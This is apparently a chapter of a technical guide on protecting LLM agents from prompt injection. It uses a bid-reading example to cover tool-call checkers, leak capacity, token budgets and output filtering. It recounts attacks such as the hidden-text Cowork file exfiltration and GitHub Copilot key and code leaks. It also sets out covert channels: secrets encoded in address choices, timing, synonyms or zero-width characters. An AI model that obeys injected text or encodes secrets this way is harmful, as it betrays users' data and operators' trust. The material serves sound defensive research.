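With the real models, the hardened checks did no better than the naive ones. The models copied the injected calls more or less as written, without trying to disguise the arguments. The hardened checks do better only when someone searches for a version of the call that gets through, so a test with fixed attacks can make a weak check look as good as a strong one.

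Even with the strictest checker in place, the models still requested the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attempts, so the low success rates came almost entirely from the checker. It also prevented mistakes that no attacker had caused. In runs without an attack, the 1.5B model made unauthorised calls 40% of the time when there was no checker, and the strictest checker raised its rate of completed tasks from 50% to 71%. The 7B model completed 99% of tasks with or without the checker.

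All the attacks that passed the strictest checker came from one task. The agent was allowed to write a report on a pressure reading, and the injected text made it write a false report. The 7B model complied in all 12 attempts at that task. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that further checking of arguments cannot prevent this. Their scoring counted only reports that used the attacker's exact phrase, so the true rate may be higher.

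The simulated column needs more caution than the others. The researchers assumed a formula for how often a model obeys an attack, but their measurements on the 1.5B model contradicted it. When they substituted the measured rates, the results for the two strictest checkers hardly changed. Their findings on human approval, and on tracking whether a session has touched untrusted text, come only from simulation. The near-zero figures for task-bound capabilities also partly reflect the study's design, because those permissions match the list the researchers used to decide which calls were unauthorised. The study counted only calls that changed or sent something, so an agent that just read the wrong file would have passed, although that would be a serious failure for the bid-reading agent.

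### Attacks that keep to the permitted tool

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, but injected text causes it to send the $100 to Mallory. The tool and the amount are correct, so checking them won't catch the theft. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking.

It is hard to prevent injected text from changing a tool call's arguments by changing the model. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activations as it reads tool results, so that injected text registers less strongly as an instruction. This stopped most attacks that called a different tool, but only 13 of 18 that changed an argument in an otherwise legitimate call. Russinovich takes this as a reason to control where arguments come from.

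ToolFence restricts tool calls from outside the agent. Before the agent reads anything, a separate language model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. This model sees only the request and tool descriptions that the operator has reviewed. Each permission covers one tool and limits how often the agent may use it. For a sensitive argument, such as a recipient, the permission either fixes the exact value from the request or names the source it must come from, like a bill the user mentioned. Ordinary code then checks every call against the permissions. If a legitimate step has no permission, another isolated model can grant one.

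To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's 629 attack cases by the tools they require. In 524 cases, the attack needed a tool that the user's task did not. In 85, it needed only the same tools with different arguments. About half of those 85 were in the bank setting. The researchers set aside the remaining 20 as unclear. AgentDojo's tool filter was noticeably weaker against attacks that used only the task's tools than against those that needed another tool.

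No AgentDojo attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of the four models tested. With Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks solved when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. The attacks followed six known templates, so the result is weak evidence of how well ToolFence would stop an attacker who studied it first. Removing the check on argument values shows its contribution more clearly. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, 45.4% succeeded against an undefended Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1% against the same model with ToolFence, and 24.0% when ToolFence ran without that check.

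In one bank task, ToolFence let the attacker's account number through because the user's own request, a trusted source, gave it as a new landlord's. ToolFence also did much worse on long tasks, where an attacker plants false records at several points to make a harmful step look necessary. Between 20% and 38% of those attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Even when a rule about sources confirms that an account number came from the right bill, it can't establish that the bill is genuine.

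ToolFence lets a read through without review only if the read is local, changes nothing and takes all its arguments from the user. If the agent found a web address in an untrusted page, fetching it requires a permission.

### A read can also send

The owner of a server sees the URL and time of every request, so a model that can request any URL can leak a stolen password by putting it in one. Blocking the connection may be too late, because looking up the server's name can send that name, including any password in it, to a machine the attacker runs.

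A fixed list of addresses removes the free text, but the choice between addresses still carries information. With *M* addresses, one request can convey at most *M* different messages, or log₂ *M* bits. A series of *k* requests can take at most *Mᵏ* forms, so

information sent ≤ *k* × log₂ *M* bits

With 64 addresses, each request carries up to 6 bits and 30 requests carry up to 180. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 22 requests. The attacker would number the addresses from 0 to 63 and have the model send the key six bits at a time by requesting the address with the matching number. Letting the model stop before 30 requests raises the total by only about 0.02 bits.

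Smaller secrets take much less. A rival's price in whole dollars, if it is below a million, needs 20 bits, which is four requests.

These figures assume that the attacker sees every request in order. An attacker who runs only one of the 64 sites sees only the requests to that site. If their timing is uninformative, the attacker learns only how many there were, a number from 0 to 30, which is less than 5 bits. If the timing shows which of the 30 steps each request came from, the attacker can learn up to 30 bits.

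Timing can also push the total above what the formula gives. An agent that can produce four distinguishable delays before each request adds 2 bits per request, raising the total to 240 bits. Storing pages after the first fetch doesn't help much, because even if the host contacts each address only once, 30 requests can form 64 × 63 × … × 35 different sequences, or about 168 bits.

A local snapshot eliminates this channel. The host fetches all 64 pages before the model reads any of them, so the requests cannot depend on anything in the documents. Every later read stays inside the host. The operator has to choose the addresses, though, because a host that followed links in the bids would again contact servers the suppliers chose. Data can still leak in other ways. If an outside company runs the model, it receives the pages as part of the prompt. The agent's answer can also leak data through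 a link or an image that the reader's browser loads.

### Files that left through a permitted address

The calculation assumes that the model can vary only the address. In January 2026, Claude Cowork turned out to allow much more. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that Cowork's code ran in a virtual machine that, by default, could contact only a short list of domains, to stop stolen data from leaving. The list included Anthropic's own API because Cowork cannot work without it.

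PromptArmor published an attack two days after Cowork's release. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document presented as a guide for the agent on how to analyse them. Hidden in the document, in white one-point text, are instructions for Claude to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's access key. The network filter lets the request through because the destination is permitted, and the file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account. No step requires human approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, here, and got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records through the same gap in another scenario.

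If the list of allowed addresses has only one entry, a request should reveal log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In Cowork, one request to one address carried an entire file, because the model could also write the request body and the key that determined whose account received it. To stay within that limit, the host has to build the whole request and let the model choose only the address.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. After the publicity, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine.

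Anthropic says it has since fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Anthropic says it used to treat the list of allowed destinations as a filter on where traffic could go, and now treats each entry as permission to use every function available there.

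Anthropic's description includes no test of the new proxy, and the flaw that Ayush Paul found in Claude's web-fetching tool became public months later. Cowork will always need some network access, so its designers have to keep looking for such flaws. The bid-reading agent's tool needs no network access once the snapshot exists, so the operator can run it with the network off.

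## Step, token and time budgets

With the network off and `read_page` limited to 40 bid numbers, the bid-reading agent cannot reach anything new, but it can keep reading the same pages. Each read takes time and costs the buyer's firm money. The host stops this with budgets, which are hard limits on the steps, tokens and time a run can use. However, an agent that runs out of budget may answer before it has read every bid.

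Agents overspend even when nobody is attacking them. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 budget overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days because of a looping fault in Claude Code. Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

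### What each limit counts

A model call is one query to the model, but it can lead to several tool calls because the model may request more than one in a single reply. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) describes agents that responded to errors by writing a chain of dependent actions at once, without waiting for any result. If the host limited only model calls, the bid-reading agent could request all 40 pages in each of the 59 replies before its answer, for a total of 2,360 reads. The bids example assumes one read per reply, so the host must enforce that limit too.

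| Limit | Possible setting for the bids | What it leaves open on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 60 | Length of prompts and replies, number of reads per reply |
| Tool calls | 59, at most one per reply | Text that the model writes between reads |
| Result size | 2,000 tokens per page | Number of pages |
| Total tokens | 4.1 million | Time spent waiting for slow calls |
| Time per call | 60 seconds | Number of calls |
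| Total time | Ten minutes | Tokens used within the ten minutes |

Sixty calls of up to 60 seconds each could last an hour, so a timeout on each call is no substitute for an overall deadline. If tools contact outside servers, a limit on tool calls also caps how much data their requests can leak.

To measure the effect of relying on the wrong limit, Khan set a spending cap of about half a cent and ran an agent that was stuck in a retry loop. In the tested frameworks that could limit only the number of steps or turns, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap because the counters ignored the length of each reply. Designers never meant these counters to control cost, but Khan's catalogue includes operators who used them that way.

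### How the tokens add up

Because the prompt keeps every page, the model processes an early page again at each later call. Let *B* be the size of the starting prompt and *g* the number of tokens each step adds. The first call takes *B* tokens of input, the second takes *B* + *g*, and call number *i* takes *B* + (*i* − 1)*g*. Adding up *N* calls gives

total input = *N·B* + *g·N*(*N* − 1)/2

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to explain how one oversized tool result can keep costing money for the rest of a run. In the bids example, *B* is 2,000 tokens. Each step adds a page of up to 2,000 tokens and about 200 more for the model's request and the labels around it, so *g* is 2,200.

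| Model calls | Total input tokens | Input of the last call |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 million | 65,800 |
| 41, which an honest run needs | 1.9 million | 90,000 |
| 60 | 4.0 million | 131,800 |

Doubling the calls from 30 to 60 roughly quadruples the input, so an operator saves more by making fewer calls than by shortening the instructions in the starting prompt.

In the table, an honest run takes 1.9 million tokens and the longest possible run takes 4.0 million, so a hostile supplier can slightly more than double the number of tokens used. This holds only if the host also limits the length of the model's replies. If the model wrote 1,000 extra tokens with every request, they would be added to the prompt for every later call, and 60 calls would take 5.8 million tokens. The total limit of 4.1 million tokens would end such a run early.

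Many providers cache a prompt that starts the same way as the previous one, and charge less for the repeated part. Cached tokens still count as tokens and take up room in the context window. Zhang and colleagues list Mistral Small 4 at $0.15 per million input tokens, and a tenth of that for cached ones. At those prices, 60 calls would cost about 60 cents without caching, or 8 cents if the provider cached everything it could. In their tests, though, caching lowered the cost by 50.2% with Mistral and by 0.9% with another provider, Groq. A budget in dollars can therefore run out at different points for the same work, while a budget in tokens does not depend on the cache.

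The host can also lower *g* by keeping less of each page. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to treat earlier tool results: keep them whole, delete them, or replace them with short factual summaries written by ordinary code. On tasks where old results merely piled up, keeping them whole raised the average cost by 21% to 36% compared with the other two methods. On tasks that required earlier results, agents with summaries solved 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, while agents whose old results were deleted solved 2 of 12 with each. Comparing bids also requires earlier results. Code could summarise each bid's price and delivery date if every supplier filled in the same form, but it would have trouble with free text.

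### Reserving before each call

A host can prevent a call from exceeding the token budget by checking beforehand that the remaining tokens cover the prompt and the longest possible reply. Suppose 100,000 tokens remain, the next prompt contains 95,000, and the reply may be up to 8,000. The call could use 103,000 tokens, so the host refuses it. If the host checked only after the call, it could already be 3,000 tokens over budget.

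```
# One ledger for the whole run, including retries and sub-agents
function call_model(prompt):
    worst_case = count_tokens(prompt) + MAX_REPLY
    with the ledger locked:
        if now >= deadline:                      stop the run
        if ledger.calls == MAX_CALLS:            stop the run
        if ledger.spent + ledger.reserved + worst_case > MAX_TOKENS:

stop the run
        ledger.calls    += 1
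        ledger.reserved += worst_case
    result = run_model(prompt, MAX_REPLY,
                       timeout = the shorter of 60 s and the time left)
    with the ledger locked:
        if the provider reported the tokens used:
            ledger.spent    += tokens used
            ledger.reserved -= worst_case
        # otherwise the reservation stays in place
    return result
```

In Khan's live tests, two common tools that track spending but check it only when a call returns each let one call exceed the cap, as expected. His own library reserves the cost beforehand and never went over. One excess call matters little for the bid-reading agent, whose largest prompt is about 132,000 tokens, but it matters more for some agents in Khan's catalogue, one of which used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

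The reservation depends on an accurate cost estimate. Khan's default method estimates cost from the length of the text and typically reserved four to six times the real cost, which can end a run while much of its budget remains. Counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer brought the estimate close to the real cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or about 40 to 70 seconds over the 41 calls of an honest bids run. Some reasoning models also produce hidden tokens that the provider bills for but the limit on reply length does not cover. The real cost of a call to these models can exceed the reservation, so Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control.

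Sub-agents can exceed a shared budget even if each one checks it first. If 100,000 tokens remain and two sub-agents each need 80,000, both can read the balance before either records its reservation, and together they use 160,000. The lock in the code prevents this by making the check and the reservation a single step. When Khan gave several sub-agents a shared budget without a lock, all 30 runs exceeded the cap. With an ordinary counter and a lock, none of 30 runs did. His library prevents the unlocked version from compiling, which protects against a programmer's mistake, but for one agent a four-line counter kept to the cap just as well.

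Retries have to count against the same budget as the original calls. If a host gives each retry a new budget, anyone who can cause a failure can obtain more tokens. The software that connects a host to a model may also retry failed calls automatically without reporting them to the host, so the operator should turn off those retries or count them. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's wider list of 110 reports, with 27, although the two people who sorted the reports agreed only moderately on the groups.

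At the deadline, the host has to cancel the model call and any tool still running, and discard results that arrive late. The host may not learn how many tokens a cancelled call used, because a provider may not send its final usage report for an interrupted reply. The code above handles this by leaving the reservation in place. Tools that start other programs need more care. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that harmless requests led agents with access to email, chat and files to start background processes with no end condition. Stopping the agent's loop would leave those processes running. `read_page` only looks up an entry in a table, so it leaves nothing running.

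The host should also reserve enough budget for the answer. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, on what happens when an agent reaches its turn limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now." In the bids example, the host can withdraw `read_page` after the 59th call and use the last call to ask for an answer. It must also reserve tokens and time for that call, since its prompt is the longest of the run.

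### Attacks that waste resources

Researchers have mostly studied these attacks using a hostile tool. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, the attacker runs a server that offers a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The server makes the agent send a series of calls, each containing a long piece of text, before it returns the real result unchanged. The researchers tested six models on two sets of tool-use tasks. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, which wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per task instead of 87, or 658 times as many. That ratio is high partly because the normal run was short, but even the smallest increase was about 65 times.

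The agents usually still completed the task during the attack. On one benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 96.2% of cases, compared with 98.1% without the attack, so an operator who checks only the answers would see almost nothing wrong. Each reply was limited to 16,384 tokens, but that does not limit the total across a run with many replies.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, added 14 simpler tools, spread over three servers, to an agent's normal set. Some prompted the agent to repeat text, some sent it back to an earlier stage of a checklist, and some gave it side tasks. Each call looked reasonable, but together they formed a loop. On seven programming problems, the average token use of a coding agent running MiniMax-M2 rose from 46,000 to 6.5 million, about 142 times as many, and its running time rose from 82 seconds to nearly 38 minutes.

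The agents in this test had limits, but those limits allowed 1,000 turns. Some runs used up their budget and ended without an answer. Lee and colleagues also tried suppressing the words models use to prolong their reasoning, which made little difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15 times its normal number of tokens on a set of mathematics problems, because the defence only shortened each step, while the loop added more steps.

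Zhang and colleagues had an approved tool return padded results that encouraged the agent to call it again. Across 243 runs with six model families, including some runs without an attack, the total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio is hard to interpret because the runs began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, and harmless runs reached ratios as high as 209. The costs are easier to interpret, at $3.40 for the most expensive attack and 2.5 cents for the most expensive of nine harmless runs.

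A supplier has less power than any of these attackers. The operator wrote `read_page`, so the supplier cannot make it withhold a page, report a false error or return more than 2,000 tokens. The supplier can only use the document's text to ask the agent to do unnecessary work. This can be enough to start a loop. *Agents of Chaos* cites earlier work in which prompt injection made agents repeat actions endlessly, with over 80% success. The host's limits then determine how long the loop lasts.

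Tight limits stop more attacks but also interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested limits on prompt size, growth between calls, tool calls, and spending. They replayed 41 recorded attacks, and even the loosest of three settings stopped all of them. But the middle setting allowed only five tool steps in a row, and it interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps.

The next experiment used a budget that grows as the agent makes progress. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, an agent completed 13 of 24 tasks. It completed 22 when the host could raise the cap to 13 cents and then 16, after confirming that the agent had reached certain milestones. The growing budget also allowed more spending in total, so a fixed cap of 16 cents might have done as well. Caching affected the result too. The fixed-cap agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when it went first and 9 of 12 when it went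 second, when much of the prompt was probably already cached.

### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these controls in one system. Before the run, the host divides the task into subtasks and fixes the order in which the agent can unlock them. The agent may plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new subtasks. Each subtask receives one token allowance, and restarting or renaming the subtask does not renew it. The researchers set the allowance by measuring how many tokens similar tasks used without an attack, taking a figure near the top of that range, and adding 2%.

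Every call then goes through reservation, dispatch, settlement and release. Reservation and settlement work as in the code above. At dispatch, the host records the call before sending it, so that it does not blindly resend it if it loses track of the outcome. At release, the host checks the result before letting the agent see it, so a call can use tokens without its output entering the prompt.

One ledger covers the whole run, and its total never changes:

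total budget = spent + reserved + unspent allowances + unallocated + recovery pool

The recovery pool holds 10% of the tokens. If a subtask uses up its allowance or the host detects a loop, the host stops normal work and may resume that subtask with tokens from the pool. All subtasks share the pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts, and neither refills. An attacker who causes repeated failures only empties the pool sooner. Separate limits cover what the ledger does not count. In the tests, these were 100 model calls, 400 tool calls, 120 seconds per tool call and 35 minutes in total.

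Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, mainly customer service for airlines, shops, banks and phone companies. The comparison agent had the same subtasks but none of the new budgets. Without an attack, the two agents did about equally well. Both completed 76% of tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the budgeted agent completed 86% and the comparison agent 83%. The table gives the Qwen results for the strongest version of each attack.

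| Attack | Tokens without the budgets | Tokens with Bounded Autonomy | Reduction | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Four added messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | From 57% to 43% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | From 43% to 48% |

The largest saving came against the attack that is easiest to stop, half a megabyte of padding, which a plain limit on result size would also have kept out. The researchers switched off only the recovery pool separately, so how much the rest of the system contributed can't be determined from their results. The saving on false errors is small, partly because four short error messages use few tokens anyway. The small gain in completed tasks under the false-error attack did not carry over to DeepSeek, where the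 budgeted agent did worse than the other agent under the strongest version of the attack.

The recovery pool was essential. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, the budgeted agent completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with it and between 21% and 31% without it. An allowance that simply stops the agent when it runs out limits spending, but it also lets an attacker stop the work by using up the allowance.

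The guarantee that spending stays within the total assumes that nobody has compromised the host, that no call can bypass it, and that the provider enforces the limit on reply length and reports usage truthfully. It also assumes that the host can verify that a subtask is complete by checking a source the attacker cannot alter, such as the airline's own booking records. This last assumption fits customer service much better than document analysis. In the bids example, the host can confirm that it delivered all 40 pages and received 40 labels, but no database contains the correct labels.

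### Bids that nobody reads

A hostile supplier can also use the budget against its rivals. The agent has 19 reads to spare, so the first 19 wasted reads do no harm to coverage. Each one after that costs the agent a bid:

unread bids = wasted reads − 19

If a hostile bid causes 30 wasted reads, 11 bids go unread. For example, if the hostile bid is bid 10 and the agent reads in numerical order, it reads bids 1 to 10, spends 30 calls rereading them, and uses its last 19 reads on bids 11 to 29. The last 11 suppliers are never considered, though they did nothing wrong.

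The time limit has the same weakness. If an ordinary call takes ten seconds, an honest run needs 410 of the 600 seconds allowed. Four extra calls that each last until the 60-second timeout would push the run past the limit.

The buyer might not notice, because the model can label a bid it has never opened, and the host in the original example checks only that there are 40 labels of the right kind. Agents also stop early without an attack. *The Danger of Overthinking* describes agents that abandoned a task because they had predicted the outcome without checking it. The host should therefore keep its own list of the pages it has returned and ignore the model's claims about which pages it has read.

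A quota on reads per document can fail as a remedy. Suppose the host allows two reads of each bid. The hostile bid can then cause only one wasted read of itself, but it can also contain an instruction to read the other bids twice. With 59 reads, the agent could read 29 bids twice and one bid once, leaving 10 unread. A quota of one read per bid prevents this but rules out all rereading, which matters little when every page stays in the prompt but more if the host deletes or shortens old pages.

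A better rule is to reserve a first read for every bid, much as the host reserves tokens for a call. The host permits a reread only while the remaining reads outnumber the unread bids. The agent can then use its 19 spare reads on any rereads, even useless ones, and still read every bid. The host must also reserve tokens and time for the first reads, because a reserved read is useless once the deadline has passed.

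The host can also choose the reading order itself. It returns each bid once, in an order that no document can influence, and allows rereads only after that. Shuffling the order in each run prevents the same suppliers from always coming last. For 40 short bids, the host could put every page into the first prompt, so that the model answers in a single call with about 90,000 tokens of input instead of 1.9 million. This removes the reading loop, so no reading steps can be wasted. If the collection is too large for the context window, the agent has to search and choose what to read, and the operator can fix the order only for a smaller set, such as the documents a law or contract requires someone to consider.

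Some runs will still end early because of a fault or a slow provider. The host should then mark the answer incomplete and use its own record to list the unread bids. It should remove the model's labels for those bids, since an invented "unsuitable" would harm a supplier more than an obvious gap. Any statement in the summary that one bid is the best of the 40 is also unsupported.

Marking the answer does not restore the missing bids, however, and it lets a hostile supplier cause delay. If the buyer reruns the agent on the same documents with a new budget, the same bid can use that up too. The buyer can instead run the agent on only the unread bids, or remove the bid that caused the rereading and have a person review it. The log makes that bid easier to find, because the wasted reads usually start soon after the agent opens it. This does not prove the bid is hostile, since an innocent bid with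 a confusing price table might also make the agent reread earlier pages.

### What one read can do

Budgets limit how much work an agent does in a run, but misleading the agent may take very little work. The hostile paragraph in the bids example fits on one page. The agent can read each of the 40 bids once and put the hostile bid first in call 41, after about 1.9 million tokens of input. Its ledger would look the same as that of a run without the hostile paragraph.

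A smaller budget would not prevent this. The host must allow at least one read per bid to avoid excluding suppliers, and the injection needs only one. Cutting the spare reads could even help the attacker, because the agent could not go back to check a doubtful claim against another page. A limit on calls does reduce how often the model reads the hostile text within one run, but the supplier can try new wording in the next tender.

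## Controlling the agent's output

The bid-reading agent writes 40 labels and a 200-word summary in its last model call. It has no tool for writing or sending anything, but people and other programs will use its answer. The buyer may negotiate only with the suppliers that got the best label, a web page may display the summary, and a second agent may turn it into letters. The host can check and restrict the answer before anyone receives it.

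### How an answer can cause harm

Models often write in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images that chat programs turn into formatted text. A Markdown image includes the address it loads from. If a hostile bid gets the model to include an image whose address points to the supplier's server and contains a rival's price, the buyer's browser requests the image as soon as it displays the summary, and the supplier finds the price in the server's log. Turning off the network for `read_page` doesn't prevent this, because the request comes from the buyer's computer. A link with the price in its address leaks the same data when the buyer clicks it.

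GitHub, a site that stores programmers' code in projects called repositories, had this problem in 2025. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) describes an attack on Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for questions about code. The attacker hid instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to a project. When a developer asked Copilot about the change, the instructions could make it search the developer's private repositories for keys and source code. GitHub's pages normally don't load images directly from outside servers, so the attack sent the data through GitHub's own image proxy. GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat, according to VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*. Turning off images is safer than filtering their addresses, because a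 choice among approved images can carry data, just as a choice among approved web pages can.

Some characters, such as zero-width spaces, are invisible. A model can encode a price as a pattern of these spaces inside an ordinary sentence, and a buyer who pastes the sentence into a letter to the supplier also sends the price. Invisible text can also contain instructions. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University attacked GitHub's Copilot Agent through an HTML comment, which GitHub's pages don't display but the agent reads.

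Visible text can also trigger actions in other software. On GitHub, an @ sign followed by a user's name notifies that person, and the words "fixes #123" can link a change to issue 123 and close the issue. If a second agent with an email tool writes letters based on the bid summary, a supplier's instruction can reach it inside the first agent's answer, where it looks like the first agent's own writing. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes a delayed form of this problem called cache poisoning. A run that handled untrusted text saves notes, and a later run with a higher trust level reads them without checking where they came from. GitHub's remedy is to keep the notes from each of four trust levels on a separate branch.

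An agent can also leak data by writing it in a reply that the attacker can read. Guan's group got agents from Anthropic and Google to post their own access keys in comments on GitHub. The attackers didn't need a server to receive the stolen keys, because GitHub displayed them.

### Restricting the form of the answer

The host can prevent much of this with a short program that runs after the model has stopped:

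```
# No model takes part in this step
LABELS = {"strong", "possible", "unsuitable"}

function accept(reply):
    answer = parse(reply)
    if answer has any fields except labels and summary:    return refuse_and_log()
    if the keys of answer.labels are not the 40 bid numbers: return refuse_and_log()
    if any label is not in LABELS:                         return refuse_and_log()
    for each bid the host never delivered:
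        answer.labels[bid] = "not read"                    # only the host can set this
    if answer.summary is too long, or contains a link
       or a character outside the permitted set:
        log it and set answer.summary = "No summary available"
    return answer, for display as plain text
```

A schema specifies the fields an answer must have and the type of each. It stops the model from adding a field such as `discount_approved`, which a later program might read and act on. By itself it restricts little else, because a text field can hold a link, an instruction or a rival's entire bid.

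A closed set of values is much stricter. The model can choose only among three words that the operator wrote, so the label field can't contain an address or a hidden character. The model should also identify suppliers only by bid number, and the host can look up the names in its own table. Otherwise, a hostile bid could get the model to misspell a rival's name or swap two names.

The summary can't come from a closed set, so it needs a length limit. The host should count characters as well as words, because a single "word" could be 10,000 letters long. It should also reject a summary that is too long instead of cutting it, because the last sentence might warn the buyer about a missing certificate.

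If the summary is displayed as plain text, the buyer sees the characters of an image tag and the browser doesn't load the image. This protection ends when somebody copies the text into another program. Many email and chat programs turn anything that resembles a web address into a link, and some fetch the page to show a preview before anyone clicks.

The host should also check the summary's text for links. Refusing a summary that contains links is safer than deleting them, because a filter that deletes `http://` once from `hthttp://tp://` leaves `http://` behind. If the buyer needs links, the host can build them from the bid numbers. These measures don't stop the model from writing "acme dot example" or a telephone number, which a person can use without a link.

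The host can limit the agent's output to a permitted set of characters, which excludes invisible characters and the control codes that can rewrite lines in a terminal window. The operator has to include accented letters in the set, or the host will reject a summary that spells a Czech supplier's name correctly. Each added alphabet also introduces look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a".

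Ordinary code can also check some of the content. The host can confirm that every price in the summary appears on the relevant bid's page, or require a quotation for each claim and search for it in the snapshot. A match proves that the supplier wrote the sentence, but the sentence may still be false. Searching for secrets is less reliable because the code has to recognise them. GitHub's specification rates its detection of credential-like strings as only medium because new formats can evade it. Guan's attack on the Copilot Agent got credentials past a secret scanner just by converting them to a different encoding.

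An operator also has to decide what happens after a refusal. If the host asks the model to try again, the hostile bid is still in the prompt and may spoil every attempt until the budget runs out. The code above keeps the labels when only the summary fails, so if a supplier plants a link in the summary, the buyer loses those 200 words but keeps the rest of the comparison. A supplier who gets the model to produce a malformed label can still block the whole answer, and the buyer then has to find the bid responsible.

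The hostile bid's undeserved "strong" label still passes every one of these checks.

### How much data an answer can carry

As with read requests, a field with *M* possible values can carry at most log₂ *M* bits. When the host has delivered every bid, there are 3⁴⁰ possible sets of labels, so they carry at most

40 × log₂ 3 ≈ 63 bits

If the summary has 200 words and the host accepts only words from a list of 20,000, it carries at most

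200 × log₂ 20,000 ≈ 2,860 bits

If the host accepted any 1,200 characters from the 95 on a US keyboard, instead of only words from the list, the limit would be about 7,900 bits.

At 20 bits per price, the labels could carry three of the rivals' prices. The summary could carry 142, so the prices of all 39 rivals would fill just over a quarter of it. The summary could hold 22 copies of a 128-bit encryption key. The labels from two runs carry 126.8 bits, slightly too few for one copy.

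A model reaches these limits only by turning its whole answer into a code, and a buyer would notice 40 meaningless labels, so a careful attacker would use less of the capacity. If ten bids could reasonably get either of two labels, the choice of labels can carry 10 bits without looking wrong. If the summary has 30 places where either of two synonyms fits, it can carry 30 bits, enough for one price, and still read normally. A model may well make mistakes following such a scheme, so the attacker might not recover the price. The operator shouldn't rely on that, since a more capable model would make fewer mistakes.

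Capacity matters for secrecy only when the attacker sees the output. A supplier usually sees much less than the buyer:

| What the supplier sees | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the buyer invited it to negotiate | 2 | 1 bit |
| Its own label | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| All 40 labels | 3⁴⁰ | 63 bits |
| The 200-word summary | 20,000²⁰⁰ | about 2,860 bits |

A firm that keeps the summary to itself and only sends out invitations therefore leaks at most one bit to each supplier per tender. If it emails the summary to the losing bidders as feedback, the limit rises to 2,860 bits. Suppliers can combine what they learn by comparing letters, and a single supplier can combine what it learns from several tenders by bidding every month. An image that loads from a supplier's server can also expose the output to that supplier, even if only the buyer was supposed to read it.

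A small capacity does not protect the decision. One undeserved label carries less than two bits and can win a contract.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026, applies most of these controls, along with limits on reading, network access and time. A project's owner writes instructions in a Markdown file, and an agent carries them out when something happens in the repository, such as a user filing an issue (a bug report or request). On a public project, the agent therefore reads text from strangers.

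GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the designers assumed the agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. Before any run, a compiler turns the owner's file into a fixed job description. In strict mode, the compiler rejects files that give the agent write permission or allow network access to wildcard domains.

The agent then runs with read-only permission in a container, an isolated environment on a virtual machine. GitHub keeps credentials out of that container so that a hijacked agent can't print them. A proxy adds the key for the model provider to the agent's requests, and a separate gateway holds the key for GitHub's reading tools. A hijacked agent can still make requests through both. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against treating the model proxy as a check on who is making a request, because any program in the container can use it. A firewall blocks every domain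 that the owner has not listed.

Owners can also limit how long an agent runs. The sample settings in GitHub's *Security Best Practices* end each run after ten minutes, and another setting disables the workflow after a chosen number of days. The guide recommends watching the logs for token use and cost, but owners would then discover an overrun only after the money was spent.

When the agent wants to post a comment or open an issue, it calls a tool that writes the request to a file. Nothing appears on GitHub yet. The tool checks each request against a schema as it comes in, and further checks begin once the agent has exited:

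1. A second model reads the proposed output, looking for leaked secrets and malicious code, and gives a pass or fail verdict. A fail ends the workflow with nothing posted.
2. Ordinary code drops any kind of write that the owner did not list.
3. It enforces a maximum count for each kind. The owner might allow three pull requests per run, and the default for new issues is one, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.
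4. It removes unwanted content from the text, such as web addresses and anything that resembles a credential.
5. A separate job posts what remains, with permission for that kind of write only. A job that creates issues can't change code.

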